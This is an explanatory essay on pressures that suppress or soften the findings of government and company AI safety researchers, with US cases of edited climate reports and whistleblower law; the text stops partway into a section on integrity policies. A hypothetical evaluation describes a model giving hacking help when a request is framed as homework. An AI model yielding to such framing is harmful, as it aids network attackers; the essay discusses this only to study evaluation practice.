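# Pressure on Government and Company AI Safety Researchers, and the Protection of Their Independence

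## What independence means for a researcher who works for the government or a company

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems fail and what harm the failures can do. Many work for an organisation with a stake in the findings, either a government that wants its AI industry to grow or a company that wants to sell the system being tested. Independence means that researchers base their findings on the evidence, and that nobody withholds or rewrites those findings because they are unwelcome. Independent researchers can still be supervised. Employers set priorities, check work for mistakes and keep some matters secret, and a research body could hardly run otherwise. The dispute is about where that authority ends. Climate scientists in the US government argued with their superiors about this in the 1980s, and the dispute has since reached AI research, where the US government's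 own testing unit stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026.

That unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The scientists in both are public employees who test private companies' models. Other researchers work for the companies. Safety staff look for dangerous behaviour in their employer's models, and social-impact staff study how the models affect jobs, elections or users. Outside evaluators are organisations that test a company's systems without belonging to the company or the government, but they need the company's permission. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification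 Organizations* (2026), such work typically happens because a company opts in or commissions and pays for the test, and either way the company controls the terms.

Much of these researchers' work is evaluating AI systems. A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether a system can do something dangerous, or will do it when asked. Testers pick a harm, write tasks or requests that would bring it out, run the system on them many times and score the answers by a rule they fixed in advance. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can find a flaw in software, and others measure safeguards, such as whether it refuses when it should. The result is usually a rate and a judgement of what the rate means, and people can honestly disagree about both. A low failure rate may mean that the model is safe or that the testers did not push hard enough, and a high one may come from a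 scoring rule that counts harmless answers as harmful. Someone who dislikes a result can therefore nearly always find a technical question to raise.

### One failed test, from question to career

In a hypothetical case, a company claims that its new model refuses to help people break into computer networks. A tester finds that when the request looks like a homework exercise, the model gives usable help in 30 out of 100 attempts. Between the time the tester thinks of the test and the time they start their next job, several people can stop or change the finding, and some of them leave far more evidence of doing so than others.

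In a government unit, the agency's leaders choose the research questions. NIST's internal order, *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024), recognises this as a legitimate duty of leaders and political appointees, but warns against using priorities to suppress findings that may affect "individual, corporate or other interests". In a company, a research manager chooses the questions, and for an outside evaluator, whoever negotiates the scope of the work does. A refusal at this stage leaves at most a rejected proposal on file. Often it leaves no record, because the researcher expected trouble and never wrote the proposal. Avoiding a question or softening a result for fear of the consequences is self-censorship, and it can happen without anyone ordering it. PEER (2018), a US campaign group for public employees in environmental work, found that some federal agencies had no publication policy, and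 argued that the resulting uncertainty acts as a "soft" gag order.

Researchers also depend on money from a legislature, a department, a company budget or a paying client. Loss of funds is a form of pressure when the funder cuts or declines to renew support because of what the work has found or might find. A smaller budget line or a lapsed contract shows that support was reduced or ended, but seldom shows why. A researcher's own financial interests can also influence their work, even when the budget stays the same. Many experts on advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party checks on those companies. The proposal recommends that a lead auditor own no direct stake in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose any stake they hold.

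The tester then needs access to the model, perhaps to a version without its safety filters, and to staff who can explain odd results. When the tester works outside the company, the company controls all of this access. It can deny access at the start or partway through a review. Suppose that after the first 30 failures the tester asks whether a filter was switched off by mistake, and gets no reply. The report must then include a caveat that weakens it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside AI companies, proposes that both sides agree on access rights before a review begins, partly so that a developer cannot narrow them during the review or block the follow-up to a worrying result. Denied access is easier to document than most pressure, since both parties keep the correspondence and the evaluator can describe the gap in the report.

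During analysis, a supervisor may ask for another run, a stricter scoring rule or a more careful sentence, and most such requests are ordinary science. An edit becomes pressure when someone with editorial control changes the wording or conclusion because of its message, such as replacing "30 of 100" with "occasional failures". The model policy for federal agencies in the National Science and Technology Council's *A Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* (2023) barred officials, including press officers, from altering findings. It also barred them from changing how a scientist presents findings unless the scientist agrees. Successive drafts provide the evidence of an edit, but they normally stay inside the organisation.

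Prepublication review is the check a report must pass before it can be released. The US Environmental Protection Agency separates scientific review, which assesses whether the work is sound, from clearance, which is managers' approval and comes after the internal scientific checks (EPA, 2018). A manager can therefore block a report that colleagues have found correct. At NIST, an internal Editorial Review Board examines all official writing, and its approval is recorded in the publication. *NIST Scientific Integrity Program* (Andrews and Zwolak, 2024), for example, carries a printed line with the board's approval date, 20 March 2024. Reports that the board rejects are not published, so they carry no such line. AI companies run their own reviews under rules they write themselves.

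Even after a finding is approved for publication, somebody chooses when to release it. Delay is a form of pressure when whoever holds a finished finding withholds it until after the decision it bears on. *Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016), a retired British judge's inquiry into government research that came out late, concluded that delay can do as much damage as indefinite suppression, because parliament, the press and campaigners cannot use evidence they do not yet have. An AI model may be on the market only briefly, so a delay of a few months can be enough to make a warning come too late. The public can see the delay if both the completion date and the publication date are disclosed. Outside evaluators face a version of this problem too. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in their labs, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective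 Independent Verification Organizations* already reports tensions over what the evaluators may publish.

The last stage at which an employer can apply pressure is the author's career. Dismissal is the most obvious penalty, but a transfer to other work may have the same effect. The National Science and Technology Council counted both as inappropriate influence when the purpose is to undermine the science. The personnel file will record the dismissal or transfer, but may give "restructuring" as the reason. For an outside evaluator, the equivalent penalty is not being invited to evaluate the next model. Some colleagues who see this happen will choose safer research questions.

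### Telling suppression from legitimate review

Suppression means withholding, delaying or altering a finding because of what it shows, and not because it is wrong or dangerous to release. Holding the hacking report for a month is suppression if the manager is waiting for the company's product launch to pass, but not if the manager is checking the scoring.

There are good reasons to withhold some material, such as possible scoring errors or classified information in government work. The U.S. Department of Justice's scientific integrity policy yields to classification, privacy, confidentiality and law enforcement sensitivities. NIST accepts that contracts can legitimately constrain research, which for an AI tester would cover a company's trade secrets. EPA has its authors consider legal problems and "dual-use research of concern", meaning results that someone could use to cause harm, before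 clearance starts. In the invented finding, the exact wording of the fake homework exercise would show attackers what to do, so a reviewer has good grounds for cutting it until the company has fixed the fault. The failure rate is much less useful to an attacker, so a reviewer who also cuts the rate needs a different justification.

Government scientists are also limited in the opinions they can give. NIST's rules require staff to get prior approval for official statements that amount to judgements on government policy. If a scientist writes that a model gave usable help in 30 of 100 attempts and adds that no agency should buy it, the recommendation is advice rather than a finding, and an order to remove that recommendation would not by itself be suppression.

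Official definitions of interference differ. The National Science and Technology Council defined it as "scientifically unjustified intervention in the conduct, management, communication, or use of science", and political interference as the same thing done by political officials or for political motives. The council added that a difference of scientific opinion is not necessarily improper influence. NOAA's *Scientific Integrity* (2022), the policy of the US ocean and weather agency, also counts impeding the timely release of science as interference. The US *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* has the broadest wording. It defines censorship as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information", with no mention of politics. But it protects employees who report censorship only if they reasonably believe it involves a breach of law, gross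 mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If secrecy rules cover the material, employees must take it to an official channel such as an inspector general.

The 2023 wording no longer governs US agencies. The U.S. Department of the Interior explains that an executive order of May 2025 returned agencies to their January 2021 policies until they issued new ones. *Scientific Integrity* (2026), the new order from NIST's parent department, the U.S. Department of Commerce, defines fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but not interference or suppression. The older texts are still the most careful attempts to draw the distinction.

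Several of them are weak because they depend on motive or justification, which outsiders can rarely establish. Outsiders can check procedure more easily, and the rules for public research in the United States and Britain together provide five usable tests.

A fair reviewer applies a criterion set before the result is known. Sedley recommended that departments settle the form of the report, the review process and its timing when they commission the work. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Statement on Compliance with the Concordat to Support Research Integrity* describes guidance under which the department would regularly clear research plans for publication before the research starts. If the tester's unit had announced that it would try hacking requests and publish the failure rate, nobody could later have called the rate out of scope. A named person should also be responsible for the decision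 on release. The publication protocol of Government Social Research, the UK civil service's profession for social researchers, requires clear responsibility for release, although government agencies outside the main departments need not follow it.

The clearance decision should be recorded in writing and made within a time limit. EPA set out non-binding practices for tracking each paper, documenting the decision and letting the author ask for reconsideration or appeal. The National Science and Technology Council wanted clearance rules to forbid "unreasonable delay" but didn't specify a time limit. The Scottish Government allows 12 weeks for the agreed final outputs of its social research. Since 28 April 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Publishing your research findings*, sponsors of UK drug trials have had to publish a summary of results within 12 months. A 12-month limit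 would be of little use for research on an AI model, since the developer may have replaced the model by then.

The last test is whether the employer treats welcome and unwelcome results equally. The Health Research Authority's *Making results public* quotes a British policy framework for health research, under which findings should be accessible "whether positive or negative". In the invented case, the question is whether the manager would have demanded the extra month if the model had refused all 100 requests. This test probably matters most, because an employer can easily satisfy the other four in bad faith. A company could announce in advance, in writing and over a manager's signature, that within ten days it will block any report that might hurt sales. That policy would fail only the test of equal treatment. A single case seldom shows whether treatment is equal, so one needs to compare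 several reports, some with welcome results and some with unwelcome ones.

Strict publication rules may also discourage officials from commissioning research. Nick Ross, a trustee of Sense about Science, the charity that started Sedley's inquiry, wrote in his foreword that some supporters of research worried officials might commission less of it if embarrassing answers had to be published. Pressure would then shift back to the choice of research questions, where it is hardest to detect.

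### Why nobody knows how common suppression is

Outsiders can't see suppression that succeeds, so they can count only the cases that became public. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund (CSLDF, 2021) cited 343 reported anti-science actions by US federal officials since the November 2016 election, from a public list called the Silencing Science Tracker. That figure supports the claim that such actions were numerous, but nobody can calculate a rate from it, because it omits unreported cases and there is no total number of findings to divide it by. The figure may also be too high, since an author can mistake fair criticism for censorship and a report alone doesn't establish that censorship occurred.

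The British government spent about £2.5 billion a year on research to guide policy, but no comprehensive account existed of what it had commissioned, how much it had published, or when. Sedley tried to compile one using freedom of information requests and could not. The departments for transport, health and the environment had online databases, but the Department of Energy and Climate Change and the Foreign Office did not know what they had commissioned because their records were scattered among teams. Sedley ended up examining cases that the press or others had already exposed. He found good evidence of delay and no recent evidence of indefinite suppression. Because the lists were incomplete, the second finding is less reassuring than it sounds.

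Exposure depends on luck and on people's circumstances. In one of Sedley's examples, a home secretary in 2007 withheld research that failed to support a planned restriction on visas for young spouses. That case is on record because of a Supreme Court judgment. Other cases become known when someone leaks a draft, or resigns and talks. A US Senate committee, in a passage reprinted in MSPB Watch's *WPEA under the Spotlight*, noted concerns that federal employees may be discouraged from disclosing censorship or punished for disclosing it. The known cases therefore tend to involve dramatic disputes and people who could afford to lose their jobs, and hardly ever include a softened adjective or a test that nobody proposed.

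Unpublished research is harder for outsiders to trace in AI, because freedom of information laws cover public bodies but generally not companies. An outsider cannot use them to get a list of the evaluations an AI developer shelved. Sedley's main recommendation was a public register of research that the government commissions from outside, so that anyone could check whether it was later published. His inquiry excluded research by departments' own staff, partly because there was so much of it and partly because it is mixed with confidential advice to ministers. Government AI testers mostly do this kind of in-house work. A register of AI evaluations would therefore have to include in-house tests, and testers would have to enter each one before they knew the result.

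## Edited reports and withdrawn funding in public research, 1989 to 2008

James Hansen, a climate scientist who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 1989 and told it that someone else had written part of his statement. Federal scientists had to clear testimony with the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which checked it against the administration's policy. Hansen's draft described computer projections of the effects of rising greenhouse gases, including worse droughts and storms. OMB added a statement that these projections were only estimates from evolving models, not reliable predictions. If Hansen had kept quiet, the senators would have taken OMB's doubts for his own. He had objected to the change before he testified, and The New York Times reported his complaint on the morning of the hearing. The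 White House acknowledged the change.

### Philip Cooney's edits to federal climate reports

Outsiders took much longer to learn how officials under President George W. Bush had edited federal climate reports. The House Oversight Committee's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration* (2007) drew on about 27,000 pages from the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office for environmental policy. Philip Cooney, CEQ's chief of staff, did much of the editing. He was a lawyer and had worked for more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, where his last job was leading the climate team.

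Cooney and a colleague, Bryan Hannegan, reviewed four rounds of drafts of the *Strategic Plan for the Climate Change Science Program*, which the government published in July 2003 to guide its climate research. The committee counted at least 294 edits, of which 181 exaggerated or emphasised scientific uncertainty and 113 played down the human role in warming. Dozens of the edits remained in the published plan. The table compares some of the wording, along with changes to two other documents.

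| Document | Draft | After the edit | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Plan*, October 2002 | Warming "will also affect Arctic land areas" | Warming "may also affect" them | Cooney |
| *Strategic Plan*, October 2002 | Simulations "have demonstrated" that observed changes are consistent with a significant human contribution | Simulations "have indicated" that the changes are "likely consistent" with one | Cooney |
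| *Strategic Plan*, June 2003 | "potentially severe impacts" | "potentially significant (positive or negative) impacts" | CEQ |
| EPA's *Report on the Environment*, April 2003 | Greenhouse gases are accumulating "as a result of human activities" and raising temperatures | Some activities emit gases that "may affect" the balance of radiation | Cooney |
| Thomas Karl's testimony, July 2006 | Climate change is "dominated" by human influences | Climate change is "affected" by them | CEQ |
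| Thomas Karl's testimony, July 2006 | Global warming "is playing some role" in hurricane activity | Climate change "may play some role" in hurricane intensity | Commerce Department |

A careful reviewer could defend several of these changes individually, and the total of 294 also needs some caution. The committee counted the edits that weakened the case for human-caused warming but did not compare them with the total number of edits CEQ made, so the count shows that there were many such changes but not what share of the editing they made up.

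EPA had the hardest fight, over its *Report on the Environment*, which it planned as its first national account of the subject. In March 2003 an OMB official urged Cooney to look at the climate section. The official wrote that the information was generally not new, but that he suspected it would "generate negative press coverage". Cooney marked up the section and wrote on the cover sheet, "These changes must be made." OMB then told EPA that it could make no further changes. EPA's staff gave the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, three options. She could accept the edits and face severe criticism for misrepresenting the science, drop the section, or refuse the edits and perhaps antagonise the White House. Whitman dropped the section, and EPA published the draft report without it in June 2003.

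Karl, the third target in the table, directed the government's National Climatic Data Center. His 2006 testimony went through the same clearance as Hansen's 17 years earlier. OMB deleted his statement that humans were very likely responsible for many recent changes in climate, and asked whether this was his "personal opinion" or the administration's position. The scientists' side won some of these arguments. The draft attributed most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases, and a CEQ official wanted it to say that they had "influenced" the warming. He said he might back off if he was wrong, and NOAA, Karl's agency, rejected the change.

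### How well the officials' defence fits the documents

Tom Davis, a Republican, opened the House investigation as committee chairman, but the two parties disagreed about its findings, and members approved the report on a party-line vote (American Institute of Physics, 2007). In the House Oversight Committee's *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (2007), the Republican minority defended the officials. It argued that nobody had interfered with any scientist's research, on which the administration had spent about $37 billion since 2001, and that the officials had edited official documents, which policymakers are entitled to comment on.

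Part of this defence is procedural. OMB routinely sends a nearly finished document to every agency it affects, and Cooney thought the *Strategic Plan* had probably gone to 17 agencies and five White House offices. James Mahoney, a meteorologist who directed the Climate Change Science Program, confirmed in a letter to a senator that he had held final authority over the text and had rejected some edits.

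Mahoney had formal authority, but a memorandum he sent Cooney in November 2002 suggests that he could not always use it. The memorandum concerned *Our Changing Planet*, the programme's annual report to Congress. Mahoney and a colleague had accepted about 80% of roughly 110 CEQ revisions and objected to others. They warned that cutting a paragraph on research needs, which closely followed the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, would make the summary "less accurate and less balanced". They also objected to the claim that climate models would be informative only "in the long run", because they were already informative. The House Oversight Committee found that the published report omitted the paragraph and included "in the long run".

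Cooney's second defence was that he had followed the science. He testified that he relied on a 2001 National Academy of Sciences report, which President Bush had requested. This explains some of his edits well. He regularly cut passages on human health, and the Academy had described the understanding of climate and health as "in its infancy". The minority also defended the change from "will" to "may" in the Arctic sentence, arguing that no one had proved any future effect. It complained that the majority had never asked independent scientists to assess each edit, which is a fair criticism because the majority's report classified hundreds of them.

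The defence does not fit Cooney's changes to the EPA report. The sentence he removed, on greenhouse gases accumulating through human activity, was a quotation from the Academy's own research council. He also added a reference to a paper by the astronomers Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas that the American Petroleum Institute had partly funded. He explained in a memo to the vice president's office that the paper began to provide a "counterbalance" to the Academy and to the United Nations climate panel. An editor who was following the Academy would have had no reason to look for a counterbalance to it. CEQ treated the Academy similarly when it edited an EPA legal opinion that the agency had no power to regulate greenhouse gases. EPA's draft quoted the Academy's conclusion that recent climate changes were probably due mostly to human activity. CEQ objected that the quotations were "extremely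 harmful to the legal case being made".

Officials also wanted the government to speak with a single voice. Any administration needs that for its policies, and a press office has to decide who answers a reporter, but it caused trouble when officials applied it to an open scientific question. In October 2005 CNBC asked NOAA for Tom Knutson, a climate modeller, to discuss whether global warming was affecting hurricanes. Chuck Fuqua, a press official at the Commerce Department, NOAA's parent department, asked whether Knutson agreed with two colleagues who attributed the recent increase to natural cycles. He learned that Knutson expected a very small rise in intensity over almost a century, and wrote back, "why can't we have one of the other guys on then?" The other two were busy, and NOAA eventually told CNBC that it was busy with an active hurricane and had no time to talk about science. Kent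 Laborde, the press officer who handled the request, told investigators he did not think that was accurate.

A White House official had a reasonable argument for turning CNBC down, which was that NOAA should be talking about storm preparations while a major hurricane approached. But Laborde doubted that Fuqua would have refused if either preferred scientist had been free. The Republican minority on the House Oversight Committee replied that the majority had relied on Laborde alone for its account of NOAA, and that Mahoney, not CEQ, seemed to have started the practice of consulting the White House about interviews. That weakens the majority's claim that CEQ had to approve every request. But the emails about Knutson are in the officials' own words and do not depend on Laborde's memory.

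### The limits on NASA's climate scientists

The law that founded NASA requires the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of its results, which makes this kind of control harder to justify. In September 2006, 14 senators asked NASA's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, to investigate complaints that the agency was blocking climate scientists. The office's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) draws on interviews with 59 witnesses, more than 10,000 pages of documents and a forensic search of six computers. Investigators concluded that from autumn 2004 to early 2006 the headquarters press office "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" the climate science it gave the public.

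NASA press officers reworded, delayed or limited publicity for scientists' findings. In 2005 a NASA scientist proposed a news release titled "2005 Ozone Hole Fifth Largest on Record". Headquarters removed the size from the title and opened the text by saying that the hole was smaller than in previous years. Investigators accepted that the new sentence was technically correct, but reporters then asked the scientist why the hole was shrinking, which was the opposite of his message. In 2004 the press office postponed a press conference on air pollution data from the Aura satellite until December, after the presidential election. Three people on the planning call recalled that Glenn Mahone, the head of public affairs, ordered the delay but let a Dutch partner go ahead before the election because US media were unlikely to cover it. NASA published other findings as web pages instead of news releases,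 and the scientists knew that journalists seldom looked there. Climate-related releases fell from 48 in 2004 to 12 in 2005, while NASA's total fell only from 734 to 681, so the climate share dropped from about 6.5% to 1.8%.

The best-known complaint came from Hansen. In a speech on 6 December 2005, he warned of rising seas and called for slower growth in emissions. Two days later, a producer at National Public Radio asked to interview him. NASA's press office offered two of his superiors instead, and refused when the producer wanted only Hansen. A press officer admitted warning Hansen's staff of "dire consequences" if he gave the interview. One motive was concern that he might move from discussing science to discussing policy, where an agency has more right to restrict its staff. Hansen still gave about 20 media interviews between December 2005 and February 2006.

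NASA's leaders blamed the refusal on George Deutsch, a 24-year-old political appointee in his first government job. The NASA Office of Inspector General concluded that Deutsch had most probably acted on an order from Dean Acosta, the deputy head of public affairs. Acosta denied it. He and his superior, David Mould, also denied receiving a colleague's email recording their spoken instructions to monitor Hansen. Investigators found the email on Acosta's computer, along with evidence that someone using his account had forwarded it to ask for advice. The search of Mould's computers was inconclusive. Two days after the findings came out, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, told reporters that Mould had his "full confidence", according to SpaceNews.

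Acosta and Mould said that the scientists wrote badly and that their drafts needed heavy editing for the public. Investigators accepted that some edits were not political, and that NASA scientists at headquarters had made a few of them. But they found the scientists' account more persuasive, partly because the press office had changed texts without consulting the people who did the research. They found no credible evidence that the White House or NASA's top leaders had directed the press office. That finding is incomplete because the White House science office never answered requests to interview more of its staff.

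The same investigators found no interference with the research itself or with scientific papers. In a separate audit of how NASA clears technical papers, the watchdog had surveyed 287 authors at four centres, and none reported suppression by management. NASA's climate scientists could publish a result in a journal, but the press office could still tone down the public announcement, delay it or move it to a web page.

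### What the 2007 survey can establish

These cases do not show whether a few officials caused the trouble or whether it was common across the government. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower organisation, tried to find out in *Atmosphere of Pressure* (2007). The first group sent a questionnaire to climate scientists at seven federal agencies, and the second interviewed 40 scientists and officials. Of the 1,630 federal scientists asked, 279 (about 17%) replied, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Climate Scientist Survey Text and Responses (Federal)* (2019).

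Of the scientists who replied, 150 (54%) reported at least one incident of political interference in the previous five years, for a total of at least 435 incidents. The House Oversight Committee also quoted the shares who had perceived or experienced particular kinds of pressure. These were 46% for pressure to remove terms such as "climate change" from their communications, 37% for officials misrepresenting scientists' findings, and 38% for websites or reports that disappeared or were unusually late.

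The figure of 54% could be badly wrong for federal climate scientists in general, because so few replied and those with a grievance had more reason to answer. If none of the 1,351 scientists who did not reply had experienced any interference, the 150 who reported it would be 9.2% of everyone asked. If all of them had, the share would be 92%. The same calculation for misrepresented findings gives a lower limit of about 6%, because 37% of 279 is 103 people. That limit is less certain, since some respondents may have skipped the question and the word "perceived" allows several people to report the same event.

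The 1,630 were not a random sample either. The Union of Concerned Scientists assembled the list from agency websites, report authors and conference panels, according to its *Methodology and Demographics* (2019). The lower limit therefore applies only to the people on that list. Even so, if the 150 scientists who reported interference described their experiences accurately, the problem was probably more than a few isolated disputes. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 110-1060*, a speaker answered complaints about the survey's size by saying that one incident of tampering was too many. That is a reason to investigate, but it does not help to estimate how common tampering was.

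Auditors asked the 287 NASA authors who reported no suppression about the release of technical papers. The Union of Concerned Scientists survey also covered press statements, websites and other communications, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that no suppression occurred. Investigators from the NASA Office of Inspector General had the agency email its whole workforce, including contractors, to ask for accounts of climate research that someone had wrongly changed or censored. They got 11 replies, none of them relevant, but they substantiated several cases through interviews and documents.

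### Pressure through funding

Hansen told the investigators that budget cuts worried him more than the threat over the radio interview. OMB had ordered a 30% cut in NASA's research and analysis funding for Earth science, backdated to the start of the 2006 financial year. The NASA Office of Inspector General found no credible evidence that anyone had used the budget to suppress science. Earth science funding had fallen by about 37% after inflation between 2001 and 2006, but investigators attributed the fall to NASA's plans for human spaceflight. Spending at Hansen's institute rose from $7.5 million in 2003 to $11.8 million in 2006. This rise doesn't rule out a cut in the institute's funding, because NASA can spend money years after Congress grants it, and its finance staff said it was nearly impossible to separate out the institute's own budget.

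Congress had withdrawn research money much more openly in the 1990s. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had paid for research that linked keeping a gun at home with a higher risk of homicide there. Gun-rights groups accused the agency of campaigning for gun control. In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, named after Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas. It barred the CDC from using injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also moved $2.6 million of the agency's injury budget, the amount it had been spending on firearm research, to work on brain injuries.

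The amendment did not forbid research, and a legislature may reasonably stop an agency from lobbying with public money. But CDC managers couldn't know which findings a hostile member of Congress would call advocacy, and the matching cut gave them a good idea of how much funding a mistake could cost the agency. For more than two decades, the CDC funded very little research on firearms. Congress clarified in 2018 that the agency could study gun violence, and provided new money for this in the 2020 budget. Dickey himself had by then come to support such research. Because Congress imposed the vague rule and the cut together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the lack of research.

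Congress withdrew funding from an entire institution, the Office of Technology Assessment. The office had advised members on scientific and technical questions since the 1970s, under a board with equal numbers from both parties. The Republican majority elected in 1994 stopped its funding, and the office closed in September 1995. Opponents argued that it duplicated other bodies and often reported too late to influence a vote. Some of its defenders suspected revenge for unwelcome work, such as a 1984 paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's plans for missile defence. The evidence for this is thin, since the new majority had promised a cheaper Congress and cut other congressional staff too. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but has given the office no money to operate since.

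Investigators could compare Cooney's wording with the scientists' because CEQ had kept the drafts, some with his handwriting on them. NASA's records were much poorer, and for most of the alleged delays investigators could not establish when a scientist had submitted a release or how heavily the press office had edited it. A funding cut is easier to trace to the people responsible than an edit is, because Congress votes on it and publishes the amount, but the loss is harder to repair. Once the NASA and CEQ edits came to light, anyone could go back to the scientists' drafts or journal papers, but when the CDC returned to firearm research, it could not recover studies that nobody had carried out in the years between.

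## The protections written for government scientists, 2006 to 2024

Nearly six months after NASA's press office refused a radio interview with James Hansen, the US Supreme Court decided how far the Constitution protects what public employees say at work. The case began in 2000, when Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, concluded that a sheriff's deputy had seriously misdescribed the facts to obtain a search warrant. He wrote a memo advising his superiors to drop the prosecution, but they went ahead with it. Ceballos claimed that they then punished him by reassigning him, moving him to another courthouse and denying him a promotion. They disputed this. He sued under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech.

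In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that public employees who make statements as part of their official duties are not speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline for those statements.

### What a scientist can say at work and as a citizen

Courts already had a two-step test for public employees' speech, from a 1968 case about a teacher's letter to a local newspaper on school funding. A judge first asks whether the employee spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern. If so, the judge weighs the speech against the employer's need to run its services. Ceballos lost at the first step. The majority reasoned that his memo existed only because his job required it, and that an employer may control "what the employer itself has commissioned or created". Unlike the teacher's letter, which any citizen could have written, an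 official memo on a pending case is something only a prosecutor writes. The majority also feared that a ruling for Ceballos would leave judges supervising everyday communications between officials and their superiors.

The First Amendment does not protect a government scientist's technical report, just as it did not protect the memo. If a manager reprimands an AI tester for reporting that a model gave hackers usable help, the tester has no First Amendment claim, even if the finding is correct and important. An opinion article that the tester writes at home for a newspaper may count as a citizen's speech. In *Lane v. Franks* (2014) the Court added that employees do not lose protection merely because they learned the facts at work. But the employer can still argue at the second step that the article disrupts the agency's work, and secrecy laws still apply.

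Four justices dissented. Justice John Paul Stevens thought it perverse to give employees a reason to go public before talking frankly to their superiors. He cited an engineer who lost his job after warning supervisors that a dam might be unstable. Justice David Souter would have let employees claim protection when the value of exposing official wrongdoing or a threat to health and safety outweighed the government's interest in efficiency. His rule would have suited safety researchers, whose duties largely consist of reporting such threats. The majority replied that employers could set up internal channels for criticism, and that whistleblower laws already protected people who exposed wrongdoing.

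The Court did not decide whether its rule also covers "speech related to scholarship or teaching". In *Demers v. Austin* (2014), a case brought by a public university professor, a federal appeals court held that it does not. A government scientist could argue that a journal article is scholarship too. The argument is much weaker for a report that an agency commissioned, reviewed and issued under its own name, because such a report closely resembles Ceballos's memo.

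### The 2012 whistleblower law and a shelved report

Since the Constitution gives them so little protection, federal scientists depend on the whistleblower laws that the majority mentioned. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 defines censorship of research broadly, but it protects employees who report censorship only if they reasonably believe it is causing, or will cause, a breach of law, an abuse of authority, serious mismanagement or waste, or a specific danger to the public. Congress defined a belief as reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reach the same conclusion.

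The Senate committee that handled the bill described this test as "nearly identical" to the one already used for any other disclosure, in a passage that appears in Cause of Action's *From MSPB Watch, an insight into the WPEA*. The committee wanted to remove doubt because it thought scientists who were unsure of their rights might stay silent. The section on censorship therefore made clear that existing law covered scientists, but gave them little protection beyond what other federal employees had.

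The act protects employees only against reprisals that take the form of a personnel action, such as a dismissal, demotion, transfer or poor appraisal. Employees can complain of such reprisals to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency that investigates them. The office can ask the employing agency to reverse the action. If the agency refuses, the office can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employees. Employees can go to the board themselves if the office closes the case or has not acted within 120 days, and those facing dismissal can generally appeal to the board directly.

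At the board, the employee has to show that the disclosure contributed to the personnel action. The agency then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. An employee who wins can get the job back, with lost pay and damages. The board can also dismiss or demote the manager responsible, fine them up to $1,000, or ban them from federal employment for up to five years. The act sets these penalties for retaliating against the person who reported the censorship, but has no penalty for the censorship itself.

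Suppose the tester in the hypothetical hacking case works for the government, and a manager withholds the finished report because it would embarrass the company. Nobody demotes or threatens the tester. The manager has suppressed research as the act defines it, but withholding a report is not a personnel action, so the board has nothing to reverse, and it has no power to order publication.

The tester could still report the matter to the Office of Special Counsel, which accepts disclosures even from employees who have suffered no reprisal. If the office finds a substantial likelihood of serious wrongdoing, it can require the head of the agency to investigate and report back, and it sends the result to the president and Congress. This is the most useful route for a tester whose report has been shelved. But the agency investigates itself, and although the office can criticise the outcome, it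 cannot release the research.

If the tester instead tells a reporter and is then transferred, the act may apply, but the tester must defend the belief that withholding the report was dangerous or unlawful. That would be fairly easy if the model was already on sale and its instructions worked on hospital networks. It would be much harder if the company had not yet released the model or the research concerned a gradual harm such as job losses. The manager might also call the delay a policy decision. The act excludes communications about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes they reveal one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. The tester could answer that the manager abused his authority or broke a "rule" in the agency's scientific integrity policy, but the tester's career could then depend on whether a judge accepted that argument.

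The act fills part of the gap that *Garcetti* left. It covers disclosures to a supervisor, and employees do not automatically lose protection for disclosures made in the normal course of their duties. A federal engineer fired for warning a supervisor about an unstable dam could therefore have a claim under the act despite having none under the First Amendment. In 2012 Congress required extra proof of reprisal for disclosures made in the normal course of duties, but in 2017 it limited that requirement to employees whose main job is investigating and disclosing wrongdoing. The act also requires the government's non-disclosure agreements to state that they do not override whistleblower rights. Its main protections do not cover staff of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence bodies, including those who test AI systems.

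Even a strong claim could take years to resolve. The board needs at least two of its three members to decide appeals, and it had too few from January 2017 to March 2022. Its administrative judges kept hearing cases and issuing initial decisions, but any case that either side appealed to the board had to wait. When the board could vote again, it had a backlog of more than 3,000 cases.

### Scientific integrity policies and their enforcement

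A scientific integrity policy is an agency's set of written rules against political interference in its research. It covers interference even when no one has suffered a reprisal. President Barack Obama started the modern system with a memorandum in March 2009, after the disputes over edited climate reports. In it, he told political officials not to suppress or alter scientific findings, and told his science adviser, John Holdren, to work out how agencies should put this into practice.

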